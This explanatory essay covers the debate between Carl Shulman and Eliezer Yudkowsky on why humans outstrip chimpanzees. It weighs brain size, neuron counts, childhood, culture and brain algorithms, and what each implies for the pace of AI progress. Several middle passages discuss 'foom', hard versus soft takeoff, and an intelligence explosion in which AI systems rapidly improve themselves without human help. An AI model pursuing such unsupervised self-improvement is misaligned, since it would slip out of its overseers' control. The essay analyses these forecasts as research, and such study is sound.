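# Shulman and Yudkowsky on the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and what it implies for AI progress

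## What did Shulman and Yudkowsky disagree about?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from the same population of apes and have brains with much the same layout, but humans have languages, laboratories and cities, and chimpanzees don't. The chimp-human gap is this difference in what the two species can do, as individuals and as societies. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) care about it because it is the one known case in which general intelligence grew out of something much weaker. They want to know whether evolution produced that intelligence by adding more of the same brain or by finding a better kind of brain.

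Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have both written about advanced AI since the 2000s, disagree about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Shulman attributes most of the human advantage to a brain about three times as large, a longer childhood in which to train it, and knowledge that builds up over generations. Yudkowsky puts more weight on better ways of processing information, and on thresholds of ability beyond which much larger gains follow. If Shulman is right, AI should improve along fairly predictable curves as developers spend more on computing and research, whereas Yudkowsky's explanation implies that one discovery could lift an AI system far above the earlier trend with little warning.

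### The gap and the two brains

Chimpanzees make and use tools, recognise themselves in mirrors, and show symbolic thought and some basic elements of language. *Chimpanzee brain morphometry utilizing standardized MRI preprocessing and macroanatomical annotations* lists these among the abilities they share with humans, and dates the two species' last common ancestor to about seven or eight million years ago. Other estimates are closer to six million.

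Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, says that symbolic language and cumulative technology set humans apart. A chimpanzee can learn from a neighbour to fish for termites with a stick, but no chimpanzee group has built on this to make nets and boats. The gap therefore depends partly on individual minds and partly on how much knowledge a group retains. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much of the difference comes from humans being individually smarter and how much from a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate knowledge.

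The most obvious difference between the brains is size. An adult human brain averages roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres and an adult chimpanzee brain a little under 400, so the human brain is about three and a half times as large. These averages vary with the sample and the method. Human averages between 1,200 and 1,450 and chimpanzee averages between 350 and 400 would give ratios from three to just over four.

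That range covers both Shulman's figure, "more than three times", and Yudkowsky's, "around four times". Shulman was speaking in an interview and Yudkowsky cited no source, but each figure is a fair rounding of the same ratio. Their disagreement does not depend on which figure is used. Yudkowsky thought the ratio "tells us very little", because he believed most of the differences between the species are "almost certainly algorithmic".

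Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in shape as well as size. *Cerebral torque is human specific and unrelated to brain size* compared MRI scans of 91 living humans and 78 chimpanzees and found a twist in the human brain that chimpanzees lack, with the left and right halves out of line with each other. The twist does not depend on brain size. So evolution did more than enlarge the brain, but a difference in shape does not by itself show that the human brain computes better.

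### Scale and algorithms

Shulman and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about scale and algorithms. Scale is the amount of computing machinery and learning time. In an animal, this means neurons and years of childhood, and in an AI system it means computation and data. Algorithms are the way a brain or an AI system processes information.

Language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, offer a simple example of changes in both algorithm and scale. The algorithm changed in 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a new design for the neural networks inside such models. OpenAI used this design for GPT-2 in 2019, then scaled it up for GPT-3 in 2020. The architecture hardly changed, but GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, was trained on far more text, and was much more capable.

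Scale and algorithms are hard to separate in practice. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who argued the question with Yudkowsky, pointed out that GPT-3 did include small changes to normalisation, the step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range. Without such fixes, he said, adding layers eventually stops working. Yudkowsky would not call that an architectural innovation, though he did call the transformer one. Scale and algorithms can also substitute for each other, because a better algorithm reaches the same result with less computation. Christiano guessed that an older network design, given similar small fixes, would lag behind the transformer by only about a factor of three. Everyone in the debate accepts that both matter, but they disagree about which accounts for most of the gap between apes and humans, and about how large a single algorithmic improvement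 can be.

### From the 2008 debate to the 2021 transcripts

Yudkowsky's side of the argument goes back at least to late 2008, when he and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, spent several weeks debating in blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation where Yudkowsky works, later collected the posts in a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson doubted that a small team could get far ahead of the rest of the world with a few key insights, since most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied in part by comparing humans with chimpanzees. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post of 24 November 2008, he described human brains as "effectively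 discontinuous with chimpanzee brains", and guessed that one design improvement had led to another in the human line, while the same cascade never started in chimpanzees. Shulman contributed two guest posts to the debate, both on software emulations of human brains.

Shulman was once a research fellow at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's short biography, *Carl Shulman*. By 2021 he was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and also advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk.

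In September 2021 the two met again in a series of chatroom conversations that MIRI published as barely edited logs. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy among the participants. According to MIRI's index, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the speed of AI progress on 14 and 15 September and resumed with Cotra on the 20th and 21st. Shulman and Yudkowsky talked on the 21st and 22nd, and Christiano and Cotra continued with Yudkowsky until the 24th. MIRI (2021) published the Shulman transcript on 4 December.

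Most of the live argument about brains took place before Shulman arrived. On the afternoon of 21 September, in the log of Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra asked how far Yudkowsky's expectations for AI depended on his belief that the step from chimpanzee to human was not mostly due to brain size. He answered that a world where size explained it would be "a pretty different world in a lot of ways", and that his view of AI would change too. If evolution had just added more of the same, with predictable returns, he said, intelligence would look less dangerous.

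Yudkowsky and Christiano then argued for most of an hour. Christiano thought the big difference between chimpanzees and humans was size, perhaps together with further changes of a kind already under way among primates. Yudkowsky said he respected chimpanzees, but that what humans do "is not just scaled-up chimpstuff".

Shulman opened *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* with five numbered points on what animal data imply for AI, covering the payoff to intelligence in different species, neuron counts, and the link between brain volume and test scores in humans. Yudkowsky did not respond to them one by one. About an hour later, he asked how independently Shulman, Christiano and the people around Open Philanthropy had reached these opinions. Cotra joked that Shulman was "the source of all opinions" there. Shulman replied that he had worked out the material on brain evolution independently,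 "a long time ago", and that Christiano had heard his points and worked out some parts on his own.

Shulman added that he had once shared Yudkowsky's evolutionary worry. He had looked into the possible explanations and still found them "not fully satisfying" without finer data on the genes involved. The conversation then moved to regulation, the economy and the signs that would show which of them was right. The next morning's session was mainly about scaling laws, the empirical formulas that relate a model's error to the amount of computation used to train it.

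### What each man claimed, and when

The 2021 log contains so little direct argument about chimpanzees that readers can easily mistake Shulman's later statements for what he said then. That evening, he cautiously suggested that differences in intelligence might follow the pattern seen in machine learning, where model size, experience and reward functions (the signals that define what a system learns to pursue) matter most. This seemed compatible with the biology, and he leaned towards it, "although it's not cleanly and conclusively shown".

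Shulman gave his full account in June 2023, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said that a "brute force story" explains a lot of what is different about humans. They have a brain more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, which he compared to a bigger AI model, and a longer childhood, which he compared to more training. They also reached a point where their groups gained techniques faster than they lost them, and the growing stock of knowledge made large brains more useful.

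In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that if enlarging an ape's brain were enough to produce a human, evolution would have done it sooner, since natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. By 2021 he was most confident in a claim about an earlier period. He held that hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees (the transcripts say "hominids"), had started out with brain algorithms that gained more from extra neurons than those of dinosaurs or elephants. He thought most of that advantage should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. He still expected many further algorithmic changes on the way to modern humans, but was less sure of this.

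This brings the two closer than the labels "hardware" and "software" suggest. Yudkowsky's strongest claim in 2021 is compatible with chimpanzees having most of the good algorithms, and Shulman's account includes changes in motivation and learning as well as brain size. They still disagree about whether more brain, more learning and culture explain most of the change from that ancestor to humans, or whether evolution also had to find important new algorithms.

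### Gradualism and discontinuity

Gradualism is the view that AI abilities rise fairly predictably as computation and research effort grow. A discontinuity is a jump in ability far above the earlier trend. Shulman gave a rough measure of this in 2021, saying that measurable software progress had not been "drastically jumpy", as it would be if ten years of gains arrived in one. Gradualists allow for such jumps in small fields. Christiano's best guess was that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, was about ten years ahead of the previous trend, and he pointed out that people had invested little in computer Go before then.

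Christiano and Yudkowsky framed their own disagreement in terms of how long an AI system would need to "foom" without human help. Both agreed that a system able to do it in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. Christiano expected years to pass between the two systems, because he pictured the required time falling smoothly, perhaps by half each year. Yudkowsky was not convinced that the interval would clearly exceed two years. MIRI's index labels Christiano's view "soft takeoff" and Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff".

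Shulman expected broadly human-level AI to lead in less than a year to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems that in turn design better ones. He thought weaker systems would already have produced a great deal of economic value before that point, because advantages such as enormous experience would partly make up for their poorer general intelligence. The word "soft" is therefore misleading if it suggests slow. Yudkowsky briefly took Shulman to be describing a slow process. When Shulman said that AI was going to be "incredibly powerful tech", Yudkowsky thought he was predicting that human-level AI was far off, and Shulman said he was not.

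Shulman told Patel that "Human level AI is deep, deep into an intelligence explosion". He expected most of the acceleration to happen before a system matches people at everything, because the process speeds up once AI contributes about as much to AI research as people do, and a system can contribute that much while still having obvious weaknesses. Suppose software improvements double the effective computing power available for AI every eight months. If AI tools double researchers' productivity, the next doubling might take four months, and the better tools that result would shorten the one after that.

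Shulman and Yudkowsky both expected the final stage of AI progress to be very fast, but they disagreed about the years before it. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to look ordinary until shortly before the end. His view allowed for a strange and powerful period of a year or two, but did not require one. He argued that AI might reach the level of a chimpanzee and earn little, since "chimps are not very valuable", and then compound very quickly once it could think in a fully general way. Shulman expected systems well below the human level to be worth a great deal already.

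## How far do a bigger brain, a longer childhood and culture explain the gap?

The bigger brain, longer childhood and culture in Shulman's explanation depend on each other, because a large brain is worth having only if its owner has time to train it and something useful to learn.

### Counting neurons

Shulman took his neuron figures from the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. The usual way to count brain cells is to cut a brain into very thin slices, count the cells in small samples and multiply up. This is slow and awkward for a whole brain because neurons are packed much more densely in some regions than in others. Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published an alternative in 2005. As she explained to Muehlhauser in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, she dissolves the tissue until loose cell nuclei float in a known volume of liquid. Each brain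 cell has exactly one nucleus, so she can dye the nuclei, count a sample under a microscope and work out the total. She then uses a marker for a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons to distinguish neurons from other cells.

Her group used this method to estimate that the average human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. She thinks the cortical number matters most for cognitive ability, because elephants have three times as many neurons as humans but nearly all of theirs are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) gives 7.4 billion neurons for the chimpanzee cortex, based on a count from one female. By these counts, humans have a little over twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, in a brain 3.6 times as heavy (1,400 grams against 390).

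The figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. It comes from four men's brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that so small a sample is compatible with a true average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. When Lent's group used the same method on five elderly women, the average was 67 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the original figure. Counts of the cortex vary even more. Pittella lists four human studies with averages from 10.2 to 21 billion, the lowest of which comes from the soup method used on 43 brains. Depending on the study, humans have between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, a smaller advantage than a brain "three times as large" suggests.

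### Why primates get more neurons per gram

Brain size is a poor guide to neuron number across different kinds of animal. A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 grams. Herculano-Houzel's explanation is a scaling law, a formula that links brain mass to neuron count:

brain mass = k × (number of neurons)^a

Here k is a constant for the group of animals, and the exponent a is how steeply brain mass rises with the number of neurons. If a is 1, doubling the neurons doubles the mass. In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman cited exponents of 1.6 for rodents and 1.1 for primates. Ten times the neurons therefore takes about 40 times the mass in a rodent (10^1.6) but only about 13 times in a primate (10^1.1).

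Later work changed these numbers slightly but not the pattern. Herculano-Houzel's review in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives a 35-fold larger brain for rodents and a 10- or 11-fold larger one for primates. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas compared 41 species and found an exponent for the cortex of 1.09 in primates and 1.69 in all the other mammals. The difference arises because the average neuron in most mammals gets bigger as the cortex gains neurons, whereas in primates it hardly grows, so a large primate brain stays densely packed.

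Humans seem to follow the primate rule. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) found that the human brain has about as many neurons as a primate brain of its size should have. The primate exponent implies that a brain 3.6 times as heavy as a chimpanzee's should have about 3.2 times the neurons. The fit is worse for the cortex alone. Pittella notes that primate proportions predict 24 billion neurons in the human cortex, well above the average in any of the four counts. So the human cortex may have fewer neurons than the rule predicts, and there is no sign that humans have more.

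Shulman treated the dense packing as evidence of a "hardware" innovation in primates, and in birds, which also have many neurons for their brain mass. Shorter distances between neurons also let signals cross the brain with less delay. Chimpanzees share this advantage with humans, so it can't explain the difference between the two. The neuron counts support his claim that humans have more of the same kind of tissue. They don't show whether human neurons are also better connected, because the counting method dissolves the brain and destroys its wiring.

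### Childhood as training time

A large brain needs time to learn, but a long childhood is dangerous for most animals. In his interview with Patel, Shulman gives the example of a small mammal or lizard with a 50% chance of dying every few months. If that period is three months and the animal takes three months to grow up, half the young survive to use what they have learned. If it takes 30 months, the young have ten times as long to learn, but they have to survive ten such periods, and only (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024, will do so.

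Far more animals survive a long childhood when life is safer. If only 5% die in each three-month period, about 60% are still alive at 30 months. Humans are large, long-lived and protected by adults, so they can survive a childhood long enough to wipe out a population of mice. Extending training is easier still for AI developers, because doubling the length of a training run roughly doubles its cost. Shulman cited Chinchilla scaling, a DeepMind formula for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training data. By that formula, he said, a human-sized brain should get "many millions of years of education". He concluded that animals are badly undertrained by AI standards, though they learn more efficiently from the experience they get.

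This training takes much of a child's energy. Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović (2013), in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, report that the brain uses roughly 87% of a newborn's resting energy and 44% of a five-year-old's. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a whole human brain uses about 500. The human brain reaches its size mainly by growing for longer rather than unusually fast. Some biologists think children's bodies grow slowly in part because this leaves energy for the brain and time for learning.

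That fits Shulman's story, but Judaš and colleagues prefer the anthropologist Barry Bogin's explanation that childhood and adolescence spread because they let mothers have more surviving offspring. Other members of the group feed children after weaning, which takes some of the burden off the mother. On this view, learning was an important but secondary benefit. If Bogin is right, human children still get the extra training Shulman describes, but the length of childhood is no longer good evidence that learning was valuable enough to wait for. Shulman also gave no estimate of how much ability an extra year of childhood adds, so this is the least measured part of his account.

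### How culture makes a large brain pay

Evolution favours a bigger brain only if the extra ability produces more surviving descendants than the same energy would produce elsewhere in the body. Shulman thinks these fitness returns to ability are too low in most ways of life, so an animal does better to use the energy for its immune system, its muscles or having young sooner.

Language and technology increased the benefits of a bigger brain and a longer childhood for humans. A child surrounded by knowledgeable people learns far more useful skills in an hour than an animal working alone. Those skills bring in food, and cooking makes it easier to digest, which helps supply the energy the brain needs. A better brain learns and invents more, so the next generation has more to learn and gains more from a slightly bigger brain or longer childhood. Shulman includes changes in motivation in this loop.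 Humans keep playing as adults and are keener than other primates to copy the people around them, so they spend more of their attention on learning.

Patel asked why other social animals hadn't evolved as humans did. Shulman answered that natural selection has no foresight, so it can't favour a slightly larger brain for the sake of language that might follow in a million years. Social animals do have larger brains on average, perhaps to remember who has helped them and who is dangerous, but for most of them the benefits of further brain growth run out before they develop language. Whales have large brains but no hands. Chimpanzees can copy a trick they see, but in Shulman's account they don't actively teach it, so groups easily lose what one member discovered.

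Even for humans, he thinks, the benefits and drawbacks of more ability have been fairly closely balanced. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and a person who needed less would have been more likely to survive a famine. For most of history infections killed a large share of people, so a stronger immune system often did more for survival than slightly better planning. This balance is his explanation for why human brains stopped where they did. It also means the loop can't have made intelligence valuable without limit.

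### Invention, loss and the Tasmanian case

Culture accumulates when a group invents and learns skills faster than it forgets them. Suppose that each century a group invents five techniques and forgets a tenth of those it knows. Its stock of techniques will settle at 50, where gains and losses are equal. If the group shrinks so that it invents half as much and forgets twice as fast, the stock will fall towards 12 or 13, although nobody's brain has changed. If instead new techniques feed more people, the larger population invents more and forgets less, and the stock may never level off.

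Shulman cites as evidence for this a comparison of continents by the economist Michael Kremer. Technology advanced fastest in Eurasia, which had the largest connected population, and more slowly in the Americas and Australia. In Tasmania, where the population was small and isolated, people lost some fishing techniques, as can happen when the few people who know a skill die.

Archaeologists dispute the Tasmanian case. Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that rising seas had isolated Tasmania, leaving too few skilled people to maintain difficult crafts. Dwight Read replied that a simple toolkit suited the island's conditions, and Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological record does not support a general link between population size and cultural complexity. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because getting other food was a better use of their time. Kremer's comparison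 is also inconclusive, because it has only a few cases and the continents differed in crops, animals and geography as well. Small groups plausibly lose skills more easily, but Tasmania is weak evidence for this.

Chimpanzees are better at culture than Shulman's summary suggests. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a puzzle box that held food, and in three months none of them worked out how to open it. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill after seeing it done. So chimpanzees can learn from others a skill they had failed to invent. The same year, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genetic traces of migration with records of tool use across Africa, and found that populations with past links tended to share the most complex sets of tools. This supports Shulman's point about connected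 groups. It also makes the difference between the species look more like one of degree, at least at the start, since chimpanzees seem to have some of the abilities needed to accumulate culture.

The dates fit his argument less well. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault, also in 2024, counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years. They found that the counts began to clearly exceed what other primates and untrained human toolmakers can manage about 600,000 years ago. Brains had already grown a great deal by then. Pittella gives a braincase of 413 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus afarensis*, an early hominin, 900 to 1,041 for *Homo erectus* and 1,350 for modern humans. At least half of the increase seems to have come before there is good evidence of accumulating technology.

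Shulman has a reasonable reply, since stone survives better than other parts of a culture. Knowledge of plants, fire or wooden tools could have accumulated earlier and left little trace. Simple copying might also have made larger brains worthwhile before skills began to build on each other. In that case, though, the loop began with something weaker than cumulative culture, and we can learn little from archaeology about how strong it was.

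Culture is a stronger explanation for the later part of the gap. Vinding argues that the leap to science and advanced technology came after early humans, who presumably had a similar potential to learn to people today. Biological change can therefore explain little of that leap. He also says individual humans differ from chimpanzees in three ways: they can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate closely within their groups. Culture can't start without these traits, so it can't fully explain where they came from.

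### Brain size and ability among humans

People with larger brains do modestly better on cognitive tests on average, as expected if a bigger brain brings more ability. In 2021 Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4, after correcting for measurement error in the tests. In 2023 he told Patel it was 0.25 to 0.3, based on large preregistered MRI studies. Across these estimates, differences in brain volume statistically account for about 6% (at 0.25) to 16% (at 0.4) of the variation in ability.

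A weak correlation between brain size and intelligence can still predict a large gap in intelligence if the brains differ enough in size. In the log of Christiano and colleagues, Christiano said that extending the human pattern down to a chimpanzee-sized brain gave a gap of about four standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread around an average). On an IQ scale, where the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points, that would put a chimpanzee at about 40. He had expected chimpanzees to be much less able than this, and the rough match made him take the "mostly hardware" explanation more seriously.

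Christiano didn't show his working, but a reconstruction from Shulman's figures gives a similar answer:

- Human brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%. A threefold difference is therefore ln 3 ÷ 0.10, or about 11 standard deviations of brain size.
- Multiplying 11 by a correlation of 0.25 to 0.4 gives a difference in ability of 2.7 to 4.4 standard deviations.

On a logarithmic scale, tripling a brain and cutting it to a third are changes of the same size. Ordinary percentages give a smaller result, because a brain two-thirds smaller is fewer than seven standard deviations below the human average, which predicts a gap in ability of only 1.7 to 2.7 standard deviations. Shulman did a related calculation for Patel, in which he took doubling the human brain as an increase of about eight standard deviations in size, and so two in ability at a correlation of 0.25.

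Yudkowsky thought the claim that chimpanzees fit the human pattern was "pretty blatantly false". He said that people with an IQ of 40 may mostly have damaged brains, not scaled-down ones. A person with enough brain damage ends up in a coma and can't compete with any primate, but that isn't evidence about the effect of size. Christiano accepted the general point, but replied that four standard deviations is a huge difference whatever its cause, and guessed that he had more respect for chimpanzees.

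Yudkowsky's objection is a good one. No healthy human population has brains as small as a chimpanzee's, so we can't check the estimate. The human data cover a few standard deviations on either side of the average, and the calculation extrapolates to 11. A correlation also doesn't show what would happen if someone's brain grew, since health or upbringing could affect both brain size and test scores. No IQ test measures humans and chimpanzees on the same scale.

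Larger primate species have more neurons, but people with larger brains may not. Among the five women's brains Goriely examined, the second lightest had the most neurons and the second heaviest had the fewest. Five brains are far too few to settle the question, but if volume is a poor guide to neuron number within our species, the human correlation could badly underestimate the effect of tripling the number of neurons. Christiano's figure makes it believable that brain size produces a large gap, but it can't show how much of the actual gap is due to size.

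### What brain volume leaves unexplained

Shulman's own doubts start from the same correlation. He cited a genetic study that found a correlation of 0.24 between the genetic influences on brain volume and those on cognitive ability, so most of the inherited differences in ability must work through something other than overall brain size.

Some of the rest of the gap may come from mutations that impair thinking. New mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them faster if they do more harm to survival and reproduction. Mutations that slightly impair thinking can therefore build up in a species that depends little on it. If thinking becomes more important, selection removes more of these mutations, and the species gains ability without a new brain design or a larger brain. Shulman gave schizophrenia as a likely example, since many different mutations can raise the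 risk and selection works against them.

Shulman's other candidates were the length of childhood, how much attention a person gives to abstract ideas, and their willingness to follow a long chain of thought. In his comparison with machine learning, childhood corresponds to experience, and curiosity and persistence correspond to the reward function. The comparison is reasonable, but he had no measurements of how much each factor contributes. A gene that makes a child more curious would fit Shulman's account, while one that improves how the child's neurons learn would fit Yudkowsky's. Both would belong to the part of the gap that brain volume doesn't explain, so nobody can tell them apart by measuring brain size.

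## Does the gap show that humans have better brain algorithms?

Nobody can identify the brain's algorithms from a skull or an MRI scan, so Yudkowsky argued indirectly that humans have better ones. If size were enough, he reasoned, natural selection would have enlarged brains faster than it did, and larger animals would have become intelligent long before humans. Biologists have also found differences in the wiring, cells and genes of human brains, but it is much harder to show how those differences affect thinking.

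### Did brains grow too slowly?

Yudkowsky thinks brains grew slowly because larger ones weren't worth having until algorithms improved. When Cotra asked him in 2021 how long the growth should have taken, he had no calculation to offer. She suggested instead that intelligence hadn't mattered very much for survival, so selection for it was weak or moderate and took a few million years to enlarge the brain.

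A standard formula from animal breeding gives a rough answer:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. The selection differential is the gap between the average parent and the average member of the same generation, measured here in standard deviations. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich took one standard deviation of brain volume as about 10% and a generation as 25 years. In one set of 99 fossils, he found that brain volume roughly tripled, growing by 11.3 standard deviations over 99,600 generations.

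As an illustration, round these figures to 11 and 100,000, and assume a heritability of 0.5:

- The actual pace was 11 ÷ 100,000, or 0.00011 standard deviations a generation. That needs a selection differential of about 0.0002. Where the average brain is 1,000 cubic centimetres, the average parent's brain would be only 0.02 cubic centimetres larger.
- A differential of 0.1, or 10 cubic centimetres in the same population, would produce 0.05 standard deviations a generation. The brain would triple in about 220 generations, or 5,500 years.

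Yudkowsky was therefore right that selection can enlarge a brain quickly. But the slow growth doesn't show that growth depended on better algorithms. Brains would also have grown slowly if the benefits of a bigger brain barely outweighed the drawbacks, as Shulman thinks they did.

In *Endocranial volume is variable and heritable, but not related to fitness*, Colby, Kimock and Higham (2021) measured the braincases of 542 free-ranging rhesus macaques. Brain volume was highly heritable, but they found no link between it and fitness. A sample of that size could not detect a benefit as small as the one in the calculation, so weak selection remains possible.

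Brain size actually grew less evenly than in the calculation. Gingerich also estimated how much it changed in a single generation, and his first five datasets gave changes of 0.03 to 0.29 standard deviations, more than 200 times the long-term rate. Dating errors and regional differences probably inflate those estimates. If even part of the variation is real, brain size rose and fell many times, and most of the changes cancelled out, leaving the long-term growth.

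Fossil studies disagree about how hominin brain size increased over time. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* found that brains grew within each species, and faster in later ones, which counts against a single weak and constant selection pressure. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that the increase accelerated. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead stresses long periods with little change. Average brain size can also rise without any species changing, if larger-brained species outlast smaller-brained ones. *Through Time and Across Traits* traces this idea to Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge.

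Direct selection for larger brains may not have been the main cause of the tripling in hominin brain size. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* reported that random drift and stasis fitted the shape of the braincase better than steady selection did. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) reproduced the tripling in a mathematical model where brains grew because their size was genetically correlated with a female reproductive trait.

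The pace of brain growth is weak evidence for either side. Acceleration would be consistent with a series of better algorithms, each making the next increase in size more worthwhile, but it would be equally consistent with growing culture.

### Why did brains grow at all?

Yudkowsky made a better argument from the brain's energy use. He reasoned that in a species near equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should add about as much fitness in the brain as in the immune system, because otherwise selection would shift energy from one to the other. Suppose a mutation lets the human brain do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking brought little benefit, the brain should shrink and the saved energy should go elsewhere in the body.

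Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky compared this to the Jevons paradox in economics. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on it in total. He concluded that some improvements in hominin brain algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable.

The growth in brain size does suggest that larger brains became more advantageous, but it doesn't show why. The advantage depends on how much ability an animal gains from more brain and how many more surviving descendants it gains from more ability, a distinction Yudkowsky himself made. Suppose ten extra grams of brain add one unit of ability, and each unit adds two surviving descendants per thousand births. An algorithm that doubles the ability gained from those ten grams raises the benefit to four descendants. A richer culture could also raise it to four, by doubling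 the number of descendants each unit of ability adds. Selection would favour the larger brain equally in both cases. Cooking could also strengthen selection for larger brains by making the energy they need easier to obtain.

Recent history is a problem for the cultural explanation, because brains seem to have shrunk while culture was growing fastest. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average brain volume of 1,499 millilitres for late Palaeolithic humans, well above today's average of about 1,350. Yudkowsky pointed out that a brain that uses less energy isn't necessarily less able, since its algorithms may have become more efficient. Shulman could answer that farming brought more infection and famine, which made energy more valuable elsewhere in the body. Even so, the growth of culture can't always have favoured larger brains.

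### Why not elephants, whales or dinosaurs?

A human-sized brain would use a much smaller share of a large animal's energy than of a human's. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that if more neurons reliably brought more intelligence, large dinosaurs should have evolved it first. Intelligence should also have been easy for elephants to evolve, since their heads are already big enough. He inferred that these animals lacked algorithms that could make good use of extra neurons.

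In his logged conversation with Yudkowsky, Shulman replied that intelligence is worth less to an animal without hands. He started from the correlation between test scores and success at work, which he put at 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, about 0.4 for less complex jobs and 0.2 for simple manual ones. If the correlation for an elephant or an orca were 0.1 or 0.05, he said, the animal would gain four to ten times less fitness from ability. The analogy is loose because success at work isn't the same as having surviving descendants.

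On Shulman's own numbers, lower returns aren't enough to explain the elephant. He noted that an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a human. Energy use rises roughly with the two-thirds or three-quarters power of weight, so the elephant uses 12 to 16 times as much energy. The same brain would therefore use a 12 to 16 times smaller share of the elephant's energy, which more than makes up for a benefit four to ten times lower. Dinosaurs are a less clear case because researchers still dispute their metabolism. Shulman said that if they were cold-blooded, they had about a tenth of the energy of a mammal of the same size.

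Shulman's better reply is that large mammals have few neurons in the cortex. An elephant's cortex has twice the mass of a human's but a third of the neurons. About 98% of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, which he thought might be needed to control the trunk.

The same seems to be true of whales. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used Herculano-Houzel's counting method on half of one whale's brain and doubled the result. The brain weighed 2.7 kilograms, about twice as much as a human's, but its cortex had only 3.2 billion neurons, compared with an average of 16 billion in humans. A primate cortex of the same mass would have about 36 billion. If the whale's cortex followed the scaling formula for non-primates, it would have to weigh about 26 kilograms to have as many neurons as a human's.

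This count comes from one animal, and the older method of counting cells in thin slices gave 12.8 billion for the same species. The older method also gave more than 37 billion cortical neurons for the pilot whale. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues expect the true number to be about 3 billion, but they base that prediction on related animals. If the slice count is right, pilot whales have more cortical neurons than humans, and Yudkowsky's question is unanswered again.

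Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied that differences in neuron or synapse numbers explained the gap. If densely packed neurons that use little energy were enough, he said, some animal should have evolved them and become dominant long ago. Christiano answered that birds already have small, efficient brains and most other animals don't, so evolution clearly fails to make many feasible improvements. He guessed, though nobody can test this, that elephants would have become much smarter within 100 million years, and dinosaurs within hundreds of millions, if primates hadn't done so first.

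Elephants and minke whales don't seem to have human brain hardware and poor software. As Yudkowsky argued, primates evolved something these animals lack, but a large part of it may be densely packed neurons, which chimpanzees also have.

### What changed besides size?

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain involved in planning and self-control, had expanded twice as fast as the rest of the brain. Pittella describes scans of 60 humans and 29 chimpanzees that showed a smaller difference. The human prefrontal cortex had 1.2 times as much grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, and 1.7 times as much white matter, which contains the long connections. These figures make sense only as shares of the brain, since the whole human brain is 3.6 times as heavy as a chimpanzee's.

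It isn't clear that humans have a larger share of their cortical neurons in the prefrontal region than other primates do. In 2016 Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the share is about 8% in both humans and other primates. A later human count that Pittella cites implies about 29%, because it included neighbouring areas that plan movement. The evidence for extra wiring is better than the evidence for extra neurons.

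Other changes are easier to connect with a particular ability. Pittella reports that Broca's area, which helps produce speech, is six times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while the main visual area is about the same size. The bundle of fibres that links Broca's area to regions for understanding language is also much better developed in humans. Neurons in the human motor cortex connect directly to the brainstem cells that control the larynx, while in other primates the connection is indirect. These changes probably helped people speak, and therefore pass on knowledge, but they don't show that the human cortex learns or reasons by a better general method.

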